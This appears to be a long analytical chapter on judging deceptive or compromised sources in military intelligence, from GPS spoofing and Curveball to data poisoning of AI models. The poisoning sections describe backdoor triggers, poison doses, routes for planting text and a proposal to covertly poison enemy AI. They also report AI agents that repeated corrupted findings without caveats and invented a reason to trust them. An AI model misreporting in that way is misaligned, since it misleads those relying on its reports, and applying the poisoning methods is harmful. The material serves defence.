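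### Sensors that fail for different reasons

On 10 March 2026, ships off the UAE coast appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that analysts at the tracking platform MarineTraffic saw that these lines did not match the headings the ships were reporting. A ship normally takes its heading from a compass, which a false satellite signal doesn't affect. This kind of check also keeps working when the spoofing pattern changes. Shukla reports that the false patterns in the Gulf changed from circles to zigzags within a week, so a filter built to spot circles would soon have missed the zigzags.

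Dagens PS reports that Sweden's maritime authority advises crews to have at least two independent ways of finding their position, such as radar, landmarks and a compass. The authority has seen disturbances in radar too, so a defender can't assume that two instruments are independent just because they work differently.

Two sources can disagree even when neither has been falsified. In September, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, gave two figures for traffic through the Strait of Hormuz: single digits from independent tracking data and about 30 transits a day from a US Navy office. Counts based on the Automatic Identification System (AIS) miss ships that have turned off their transmitters, which may explain much of the gap. A planner who relied on AIS alone would have thought that very few ships were using the strait.

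When several sources estimate the same quantity, a program can take the median, the middle value. Suppose five observers report how far along a road a convoy is. Three honestly report 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 km, and two falsely report 40 km. The average is about 22 km, far from any of the reports, but the median is 10.2 km. If three of the five report 40 km, the median is also 40 km. A program needs at least 2f + 1 sources, and so an honest majority, to keep the median within the range of the honest answers when f sources are false.

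The condition is stricter when several headquarters each keep their own picture and have to agree on it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that, without signatures, agreement despite f liars requires at least 3f + 1 parties. With three headquarters, suppose A tells B that the depot is occupied and C that it is empty. When B passes on what it heard, C can't tell whether A or B is lying. With a fourth headquarters, the three that heard from A can compare all three versions and take the majority, so one liar can't make the honest headquarters disagree. Signatures relax the requirement, since B could show C the message that A signed.

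Both formulas assume that sources fail independently. In the Gulf of Gdańsk, every ship within reach of the spoofing signal reported the same false coordinates. If five receivers each had a 10% chance of being fooled and failed independently, three or more would be wrong together only 0.9% of the time. If one transmitter reached all five, they would all be wrong 10% of the time, and so would their median, so the five should count as one source.

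Agreement between ships' reported positions can even reveal that the positions are false. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) shows a dozen ships apparently circling over an oil refinery. Real ships can't sail over a refinery or occupy the same position, and a program that checked each track separately would miss the shared position.

### Captured radios and stolen accounts

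From 1942 to 1944, German intelligence sent false reports to London over captured radios in the occupied Netherlands, in an operation later known as the Englandspiel, or England game.

In March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), and made him keep transmitting. As a security check, SOE operators were meant to include deliberate mistakes in their messages and leave them out if they were under enemy control. Lauwers left his out, but London carried on as normal and told him about the next agents to arrive, so German troops were waiting when they landed. The Germans eventually ran more than a dozen radio links this way and captured more than 50 agents, most of whom they later killed.

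Staff in London could explain away a missing security check because free operators forgot them too. If a free operator omits the check in 10% of messages and a captured one in 90%, one omission has a likelihood ratio of 9. A prior 5% chance of capture then rises to 32% after one omission and 97% after three in a row. The 97% figure assumes that a free operator's omissions are independent, which may not hold because some operators are careless. But SOE could have compared each operator with his training record or asked him something only he would know.

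Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, noticed a different clue. In his memoir *Between Silk and Cyanide*, he recalls that agents elsewhere, coding in cold rooms with the police nearby, regularly sent messages too garbled to read, but the Dutch agents hardly ever did. A feed with fewer errors than its working conditions would normally produce deserves suspicion, though most automatic quality checks would rate it highly.

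The Germans also used the captured radios to discredit agents who could expose the deception. When two agents escaped in 1943 and reached Switzerland with the truth, the Germans radioed London that the pair had gone over to the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they arrived. Analysts should not rely on a suspect channel to judge a source who says it is compromised.

A stolen account is a modern equivalent of the captured radio. In July 2025 NBC News reported on a US Department of Homeland Security memo about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had been inside one state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024. The hackers took administrator credentials, network diagrams and data that the network exchanged with its counterparts in every other state. The memo describes theft, and there is no public sign that the hackers altered anything. Still, someone with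 an administrator's password may be able to change a database as well as read it, which could put nine months of records in doubt.

Defenders can set test tasks to find out who controls an account. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst. A command centre mixed tasks with known answers into the team's work, such as planted objects for the robots to find and familiar images for the analyst to label. Each wrong answer lowered a member's trust score. If the score fell below a set level, the centre reinstalled the robot's software, retrained the AI or replaced the analyst. The abstract gives a mission success rate of about 80% under frequent attack, while the introduction gives 60%. Either would be a good result, but only in simulation. The method also works only if compromised members misbehave on the test tasks,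 and the Germans would have answered such tests correctly for months to protect a channel that brought them agents.

### Planted and altered documents

Captured papers seem trustworthy because their owner apparently didn't mean the enemy to read them. British intelligence exploited this in April 1943 in Operation Mincemeat. A submarine released a body dressed as a Royal Marines officer off the Spanish coast. The body carried letters that pointed to Allied landings in Greece and Sardinia, when the real target was Sicily. Spanish officials let the Germans copy the letters, and German commanders sent reinforcements to Greece, among other places.

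The planners had given the officer an identity card, love letters and a stern note from his bank. A German who checked these details would learn little about whether the landings would happen, because a good forgery would pass the same checks. If 95% of genuine letters and 90% of professional forgeries pass an inspection, passing has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. It is better to check whether a source the enemy cannot influence confirms the claim. The Germans had other reports pointing to Greece, but British deception staff supplied many of those too.

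Altered documents are harder to detect because most of what they contain is true. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a case in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). Hackers stole emails from David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia, and the pro-Russian group CyberBerkut published a selection in October 2016. One file was a real report about a project at Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster, which someone had edited to make the project seem to pay for articles by other Russian journalists and by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Citizen Lab could show every change because Satter still had the original.

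An analyst who spot-checks a captured file can easily miss a planted statement. Suppose a file contains 40 statements, two of them false, and she checks ten at random. There is a 56% chance that all ten are true, and she may then trust the whole file, including a statement planted to mislead her. A forger will also choose a statement that is hard to check. Any claim that would change a decision therefore needs its own confirmation, even if the rest of the file proves accurate. A source grade for the whole document doesn't show which statements have been confirmed, and a program that splits the document into separate facts will copy the grade to the false ones too.

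### Rejecting, down-weighting or quarantining a feed

Once a feed looks suspect, its reports can be discarded, given less weight or quarantined. Quarantined reports stay visible to investigators but are kept out of the fused estimate and the recommendations until someone clears them.

It makes sense to reject a report that can't be true, such as one that shows a container ship doing 100 knots. Rejecting a whole feed merely because it looks odd is a poor response. It also discards the feed's true reports, and an enemy who learns the rule can make a good feed look bad so that its owners switch it off.

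Giving each report less weight works for a feed with a known, ordinary fault, such as a camera in fog. It fails if an enemy may control the feed and keeps sending reports, because the weights still add up even though the repeats provide almost no new evidence, as with the depot. A program could instead cap the combined weight of all the feed's reports. If there is a 20% chance that the enemy controls the feed, no number of "occupied" messages can justify a likelihood ratio above 5.

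If an enemy may control the feed, quarantine is usually the better choice. It keeps the evidence and lets staff restore the reports if the suspicion proves wrong. Staff must also withdraw what the feed has contributed since they last knew it was sound, which in the Guard's case could mean nine months of records. The map must also show the gap. Kpler, an energy-data firm, began filtering out doubtful ship positions in March, Schuler reports. A military map that did this without a label would show empty water where ships might be.

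The officer approving a target should still see any report from a quarantined feed that would stop the strike, such as a warning that there are children in the building, marked as unconfirmed. An enemy could plant false warnings to shield a real target for a while, but checking a warning only delays the strike, while ignoring a true one could kill the people inside.

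## Keeping poisoned data out of models and document stores

Quarantining a feed removes its reports from the fused estimate, but not from a model that has already learned from them. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or looks up, comes in three types.

An attacker can skew what a model learns. If enough mislabelled pictures of fuel trucks get into the training set, the model will misread fuel trucks in everyday use. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a narrower attack in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or a painted mark, and then does what the attacker chose. An attacker can also put false documents in the store that many chatbots search before answering, a step developers call retrieval. A false document can then end up in the answer even though the model itself is unchanged. Maven has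 tools that answer questions about uploaded documents, so this risk applies to it.

| Type | What the attacker needs | When the effect appears | What a defender could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed training data | A way to get text, images or labels into the training set | In ordinary use, from the first day | Errors on test questions with known answers, if the test covers the subject |
| Backdoor | The same, or access to the finished model, plus a trigger that will turn up in later inputs | Only when the trigger appears, perhaps years later | Nothing unusual in normal tests, but possibly traces in the model's internal numbers |
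| False document in a store | A way to place a document where the system searches | When someone asks a question that brings it up | The document itself, if the answer cites it |

A single false document in a large store can determine a model's answer. Suppose a store holds 100,000 documents and the software gives the model the five that best match a question. One forged memo about a depot is only 0.001% of the store, but it may be one of the five documents the model receives when a planner asks about that depot.

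### How much poisoned text a backdoor takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. This made large models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need to poison a huge amount of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

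The backdoor was a harmless one, meant to make the finished model write gibberish after seeing a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

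The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters for armed forces because they may fine-tune a bought model on their own data.

People have quoted the number 250 more widely than the experiment supports. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and teaching one to subtly misjudge depots might take far more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

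Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether hidden behaviour planted in a model's training data survives later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three small models, then trained each on clean data to make an agent that carries out computer commands. The poisoning was designed to make the agent issue a harmful command in response to a trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in the victim's own work, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Both figures rose with model size, and the models scored normally on clean tests.

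The 92.7% figure counts any success in 32 attempts, which makes the backdoor look more dependable than it is. The average success rate per attempt could be as low as 8%, though that may still be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day. The 0.1% dose was also large, at 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. However, the 4-billion-parameter model still showed some effect at 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's dose.

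Both experiments put the poison directly into the training set, but a real attacker would have to get it there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections, using simulated comments rather than posting real ones. Of the web pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. On those pages, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. An attempt on a randomly chosen page therefore has a 0.13% chance of success. Getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempts, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

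Their results on survival are the opposite of Hu's. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then gave the models clean instruction training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. The results may differ because instruction training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can remove a general bias, but never includes the trigger, so nothing corrects a backdoor. Neither team tested that explanation, and all of these models are far smaller than those armed forces now buy.

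### Agents that fetch a corrupted dataset

An attacker gets quicker results through retrieval. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) took real datasets on five public topics, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, and made corrupted copies with misleading documentation. They put the copies in private repositories that looked public to the AI agents. Without mentioning any dataset, they then asked three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to research the topics.

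The agents downloaded the corrupted dataset in 84% of 450 runs. The final write-up contained the false findings with no caveat in 49.6% of runs, and the agent flagged a problem in only 6%. Even then, it usually attributed the problem to honest error. Gemini reported the false findings without a caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. Corrupting the data to reject a true hypothesis worked about as well as corrupting it to exaggerate one.

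Asking the agents for a more critical analysis cut the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, but largely because the agents searched differently and never downloaded the corrupted data, or dropped it for unrelated reasons. They were not reliably better at recognising it. Some agents also made up reasons to trust it. One falsely claimed that the study behind the corrupted dataset had been pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan in advance.

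The team then tried two defences. Agents told to act as rigorous scientists still reported a false result without a caveat in 16.7% of runs. Adding a five-part audit cut that to zero. The audit had the agents look for papers that cited the dataset, check download counts and similar signs of use, run simple statistics, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone had manipulated it. The agents flagged the poisoning in 77% of the audited runs.

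Zero in 150 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. More importantly, the test reused the earlier corrupted datasets, so nobody had designed them to pass the audit. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities. An intelligence analyst may have only one dataset on an enemy's new depots, and so nothing to compare it with, and a state forger would check that the averages looked normal. The audit could also flag honest data, and an agent that refused every unfamiliar source would avoid poisoned data but be of little use.

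### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through planted text is Russian. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a European language model, cites investigators who counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and concluded that its main target was AI training data. It also cites an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

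That audit asked about stories the network was already known to push, so a normal user would not see false answers a third of the time. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. They thought the chatbots referred to those sites mostly because there were few other sources on obscure subjects. Their study was small too, and the two teams used different questions, so the results don't really contradict each other.

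Neither result shows that the network changed what a model learned. A chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda article the morning it is published, without any change to its training. A tester can distinguish retrieved claims from learned ones by switching off search and asking again. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval, and blocking the sites should fix it.

The *TildeOpen LLM* developers excluded the network's sites from their training data anyway. This precaution seems sensible because the pages were of little value, but it isn't evidence of how well the propaganda works.

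### How worried armed forces should be

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for the Israeli think tank INSS, Hershkovitz (2026) considers poisoning a practical threat to intelligence, targeting and other government systems. He argues that attackers don't need to break into anything classified if they can leave corrupted material where future systems will pick it up. He is especially concerned about dormant poisoning, which stays hidden until a crisis. He also points out that analysts and models rely on some of the same sources, such as Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a model's answer there may be counting the same corrupted page twice.

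His main cases are less alarming than his conclusion, and none involved a military system. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to post abuse in 2016; manipulations of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; the Pravda network; and a study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who also want stronger safeguards, describe poisoning and hidden triggers as failures that have been seen in experiments and could plausibly affect military software.

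*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects from military AI posed less risk than academic papers implied. An attacker would need detailed knowledge of the target system and a practical way to reach it, and could often use simpler tricks instead.

The first of those obstacles has shrunk for language models. Hu's simulated attacker knew nothing about the model's design or its later training, and could only add text to the training set. The second still protects a system trained on an armed force's own drone footage, at least from outsiders. An attacker who relies on a trigger also has to show it to the right model at the right time, possibly years later, without knowing which model the target will have bought. For most attackers, a decoy tank or a false radio signal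 will be cheaper and more predictable than poisoning, which makes more sense for a patient state with someone on the inside.

### Proposals to poison an enemy's systems

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the US should covertly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia in peacetime. He thinks poisoning would cost little and be expensive to detect, and that even a suspicion of tampering could make rival commanders hesitate to use their own systems. US law allows covert action if the president approves it and notifies Congress.

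Conti raises several objections himself. Rivals could retaliate, and the US is vulnerable because it uses a lot of open-source, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, the enemy could blame the US. Poisoning might also erode trust in AI in general. He thinks national security outweighs these risks, as long as lawyers and commanders supervise the operations closely.

The risk to civilians is harder to contain than Conti allows. An enemy may, as he accepts, keep using a targeting system that has become less accurate, and some of its errors will harm civilians. He would limit this with triggers that work only in defined military situations. Hu's results partly support this approach, because the hidden behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger. But variants of the ordinary-text trigger that weren't in the poisoned documents also worked, so the attacker didn't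 fully control what set off the behaviour. The attacker also can't recall the poison if the war ends or the enemy passes the model to someone else.

### Controlling sources and screening data

The easiest defence is to control what goes in. For a document store, staff can admit only files with a known origin and log who added each one. They can do the same for fine-tuning data, but not for the huge web collections used to train commercial language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that no single organisation can fully vet these collections. A military buyer can ask how its supplier filtered the data, but will have trouble checking the answer.

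Spot checks are unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter experiment were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Automatic filters can check every document, but they screen for bad writing, and a false claim can be well written. In the comment experiment, natural comments passed the filters only slightly more often than planted ones, 7.2% against 5.5%. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed crude poison such as gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. Comparing claims with other sources will therefore usually protect against false information better than a quality filter.

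### Inspecting the finished model

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme from 2020 to find backdoors in models whose training data the buyer can't see. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the inspector has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

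TrojAI scored detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Four teams scored 1 in one language-model round, where the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the same detectors were tested on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, some scores fell, in the worst case to about 0.5. In an earlier round, on models that answered questions about a text, weaker backdoors hardly affected the scores.

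The language-model result is worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. The programme also didn't cover models much above seven billion parameters, and it describes today's large language models as an unsolved security problem.

Backdoor detectors also raise false alarms, because clean models often learn accidental shortcuts that can look like backdoors, such as labelling an image "cow" because it shows grass. Suppose 1% of the models on offer contain a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a flagged model has only about a 15% chance of being backdoored. That would justify examining the model more closely or choosing a different supplier, but not accusing the supplier of tampering.

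### Red teams

A red team attacks a system as an enemy would, before a real enemy does. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build such a team for battlefield AI. Its planned methods include data poisoning and physical attacks on what a sensor detects.

Red teams would struggle to find a backdoor that somebody else planted because they would have to guess the trigger, and even a correct guess may not reveal it. If Hu's rare-string backdoor worked equally often on every prompt, a tester who used the right trigger ten times would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Red teams are better at testing whether poisoned data can get in. They can add a marked false document to a test copy of the store, or harmless bad examples to a trial fine-tuning set, and see which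 checks, if any, catch them.

### Recovering when retraining is slow

Staff can recover from a false document fairly quickly by deleting it, rebuilding the search index and looking for answers that used it. A poisoned model is much harder to repair, and retraining a large one can take months.

The TrojAI teams tried to remove backdoors by training models further and by removing parts of the network. Some methods weakened the backdoors while keeping most of the model's normal accuracy, but Reese and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure a treated model is clean. I would use these repairs to keep a low-stakes tool running until a replacement arrives, but I would not use the repaired model for targeting.

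An older version of the model is a better fallback if it predates the poisoning, but often nobody knows when the poisoning happened. Another supplier's model may help, though it could have learned from the same poisoned web pages. Changing suppliers, as the Pentagon did this year, also takes time.

Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will get through, and to rehearse working with AI output that is plausible but unreliable. In a targeting cell, that could mean practising with the language model switched off, so that analysts can still work from the original reports. The cell should also record which version of the model contributed to each assessment. If a version turns out to be poisoned, staff can reopen the assessments that used it, starting with any sites still on the target list.

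## Combining reports from allies and other partners

A headquarters that finds a poisoned model can search its own records for the assessments that used it. It has much less information for checking an ally's report, which usually arrives as finished text with the source's identity removed. The ally may have good reasons for this, but the analyst then has to judge the ally's reliability as well as the report's.

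A partner's reporting can fail in four ways. The partner may make an honest mistake, such as counting tarpaulins at a depot as trucks. It may accurately pass on the claims of a source who is lying or under enemy control. It may shape its reports to suit its own interests, perhaps because it wants the depot bombed. Or it may withhold information, such as the raw footage, the informant's history or the next warning. Asking the same partner for more reports helps only with honest mistakes.

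### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion, the US belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants was based mainly on the claims of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A presidential commission reconstructed the case in the Robb-Silberman report (2005). The public text doesn't name the country that controlled him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identifies it as Germany.

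Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned Curveball and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, a Pentagon service that handles human sources. Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let American officers question him, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and knew no English. Kundnani (2011), drawing on a book by the reporter Bob Drogin, writes that the BND also refused because a senior official in Berlin feared another scandal over German companies, as Curveball had said that Iraq was using German-made equipment.

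Defense HUMINT never tried to validate Curveball, the Iraqi source. Its officials told the commission that it was only a "conduit" and that validating him was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts found his story detailed, technically plausible and consistent with earlier intelligence, but those checks could not show whether he had been where he claimed. After the invasion, investigators interviewed his former supervisors and relatives and obtained his travel records. His office had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there, and he was abroad during a fatal accident in 1998 that he claimed to have witnessed.

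Several people had raised doubts before the war:

| When | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA met Curveball for a medical check and found him hung over and speaking excellent English | The employee told CIA officials informally, and an email repeated the concern to supervisors on 4 February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him | CIA weapons analysts saw the messages, but analysts at other agencies did not |
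| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took | Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service that received his reports said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | CIA analysts saw the message and kept their confidence in him |
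| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator | CIA officials disagree about how far up the warning went |

The BND representative added that his service would deny these doubts if anyone asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the same conclusion. He could not have recognised the warning's importance without knowing how much of the case came from one man.

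In December 2002, one of the division chief's subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. An analyst replied that another source had corroborated him. The subordinate objected that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the sites, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst prevailed, and a summary written the next day described Curveball as "credible".

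By then, in a national estimate that October, the intelligence agencies had told policymakers they had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological weapons. The estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and the others had supplied one each. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that anyone had told him of the doubts. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May.

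Five senior officials from the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, blamed the Americans in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. They said that they had warned Washington, and that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the accident story, in which he was present at a production run. Transcripts of his interviews might settle the point. The CIA asked the BND for them 12 days before Powell's speech, and its local station was still trying to get them three days later.

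The commission mostly blamed the analysts' assumptions. The analysts were so sure Iraq was hiding something that they took the wall, and years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors, as signs of successful concealment. Almost nothing can change an analyst's mind if she counts a failed search as evidence of good hiding.

### Partners with something to gain

The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to gain permanent asylum, and one of its officers noticed that he became less cooperative once he no longer needed help with resettlement. Investigators found no sign that anyone had directed him.

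They did find such direction in another case. The Iraqi National Congress (INC) was an exile group that wanted the US to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to the commission, the October estimate used two INC-linked sources whom the agencies later judged to be fabricators. One had reported a possible new nuclear facility, and the CIA concluded that the INC was directing what he told American intelligence. The case shows that an interested partner can get false reports into a finished product. It doesn't show that these reports led to the war, since the commission judged that the two sources had a negligible effect on the overall estimate.

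A self-interested tip can do harm faster on a battlefield. In August 2008, US and Afghan forces raided Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. The UN counted 90 dead civilians, while US military investigators counted 33. Afghan officials said a local rival had fed the Americans false information, but the US investigators judged the intelligence credible. Such tips are hard to check because outsiders cannot easily tell a feud from an insurgency.

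The likelihood ratio can account for a source's motive. Suppose a militia commander calls a rival an insurgent 90% of the time when the rival is one and 60% of the time when he isn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the accusation would raise a 10% probability that the rival is an insurgent only to 14%. The commander probably has a strong reason not to accuse his own cousin, so he might do so 30% of the time when the cousin is an insurgent and 1% of the time when he isn't. That ratio of 30 would raise the same 10% probability to 77%. A single grade for the commander would hide this difference, as it did for the informant in the rail yard.

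### When a partner stops sharing

In March 2025, the US paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine to press its government towards peace talks. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that President Trump had asked for the pause (Bruton, 2025, *CIA director says US has paused intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). One Ukrainian officer said he received his last American coordinate for a long-range drone strike on 3 March, according to the Daily Herald. The US also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that Washington had bought, which Ukrainian forces used to track Russian troops and assess strike damage. The US geospatial agency and the supplier, Maxar, confirmed the suspension (Malay Mail, 2025). The pause also affected warnings of drone and missile attacks, according to a New York Times report cited in Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info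 about incoming Russian* (2025).

Ukraine still had other satellite images, and the two governments announced on 11 March that the US would lift the pause immediately. Because the Americans had declared the pause, Ukrainian staff at least knew that they could infer nothing about Russian activity from a lack of American reports.

They had no such certainty in October 2026. Two months earlier, *US intelligence flow to Ukraine rebounds* (Gokmen, 2026) had quoted a senior US senator as saying that intelligence sharing was back to previous levels. The Financial Times then reported that the US had threatened to end the sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian oil refineries. On 12 October, five Russian missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded. An official told the Kyiv Independent that when Ukrainian commanders asked why no warning had come, the Americans said they had not seen the launch,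 which the official called a weak excuse (*US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says*).

It may have been true. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, said that allied systems sometimes miss launches of the S-400, the type of missile used that night (summarised in UA.News' *Zelenskyy thanked Trump for resuming the exchange of intelligence with the U.S*). President Zelensky later said that warnings had stopped for three days and then resumed. Trump denied any interruption at the time. In December, UNIAN's *Уиткофф и Кушнер отрицают прекращение передачи разведданных Украине* relayed a journalist's account that two of Trump's envoys had told senators the same, angering members of both parties.

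Suppose a staff thinks there is a 10% chance of a launch tonight, and its partner warns of 95% of launches and never raises a false alarm. If no warning comes, the chance of a launch falls to about 0.6%. But if there is also a 20% chance that the partner has stopped sharing warnings without saying so, the chance of a launch falls only to about 2.6%.

A strike that comes without a partner's warning is also evidence about whether the partner is withholding warnings. Starting from the same 20% suspicion, one missed warning raises the probability of withholding to 83% if the partner normally misses 5% of launches, but only to 33% if it misses half the launches of that type of missile. Beskrestnov's technical point therefore matters more to the answer than either government's denial or accusation.

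A partner could send a regular message confirming that it is watching and has seen nothing. If the messages stopped, software could then mark the feed as down instead of showing no air threats. A partner could still withhold warnings while sending the messages, but it would have to lie, and many governments would find that harder than staying silent.

### Counting one source twice

In the depot example, two independent "occupied" reports from sound feeds raised the probability from 10% to 88%. If two allies send those reports through one liaison account with a 20% chance of enemy control, the likelihood ratio for the pair is only:

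$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8^2 + 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2} = \frac{0.712}{0.208} \approx 3.4$$

The result is about 28%, the same as for two reports from one suspect feed. Even if the two allies have separate and excellent observers, it makes little difference, because whoever controls the account can overwrite both reports.

When the channel is sound, the danger is that the second ally is only repeating what it heard from the first. In that case its report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 47%, the figure for one report. Often nobody knows whether this has happened, so the table shows the probability for different chances that the second report is a copy.

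| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability that the depot is occupied |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 47% |

A 10% chance of copying already costs nine points, because a copied false alarm is much more common than two independent ones.

The error grows with the number of reports. If a program gave each of Curveball's 100 reports a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence, and multiplied the ratios as if the reports were independent, the combined ratio would be about 13,800. That would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to above 99%.

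A headquarters can receive its own information back from allies. For example, it may share an estimate with one ally, which includes it in a report to a second ally, and the second ally then sends it to the headquarters as new information. Shared platforms speed up such loops, and each rewrite removes some of the wording that would have shown the information was a copy.

### Combining estimates when the overlap is unknown

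The same problem arises with measurements. Two partners may each send an estimate of a convoy's position with its margin of error, and both may have used the same satellite image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a text on robotics, warns that treating such estimates as independent produces overconfident results. It recommends a method called covariance intersection:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}$$

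$$\hat{x} = P\left(\omega P_A^{-1}\hat{x}_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat{x}_B\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_A$ and $\hat{x}_B$ are the two estimated positions, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are their covariances, which describe how large the errors are in each direction. The program chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 to make the combined error as small as possible. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, the program never counts more than one full estimate's worth of information.

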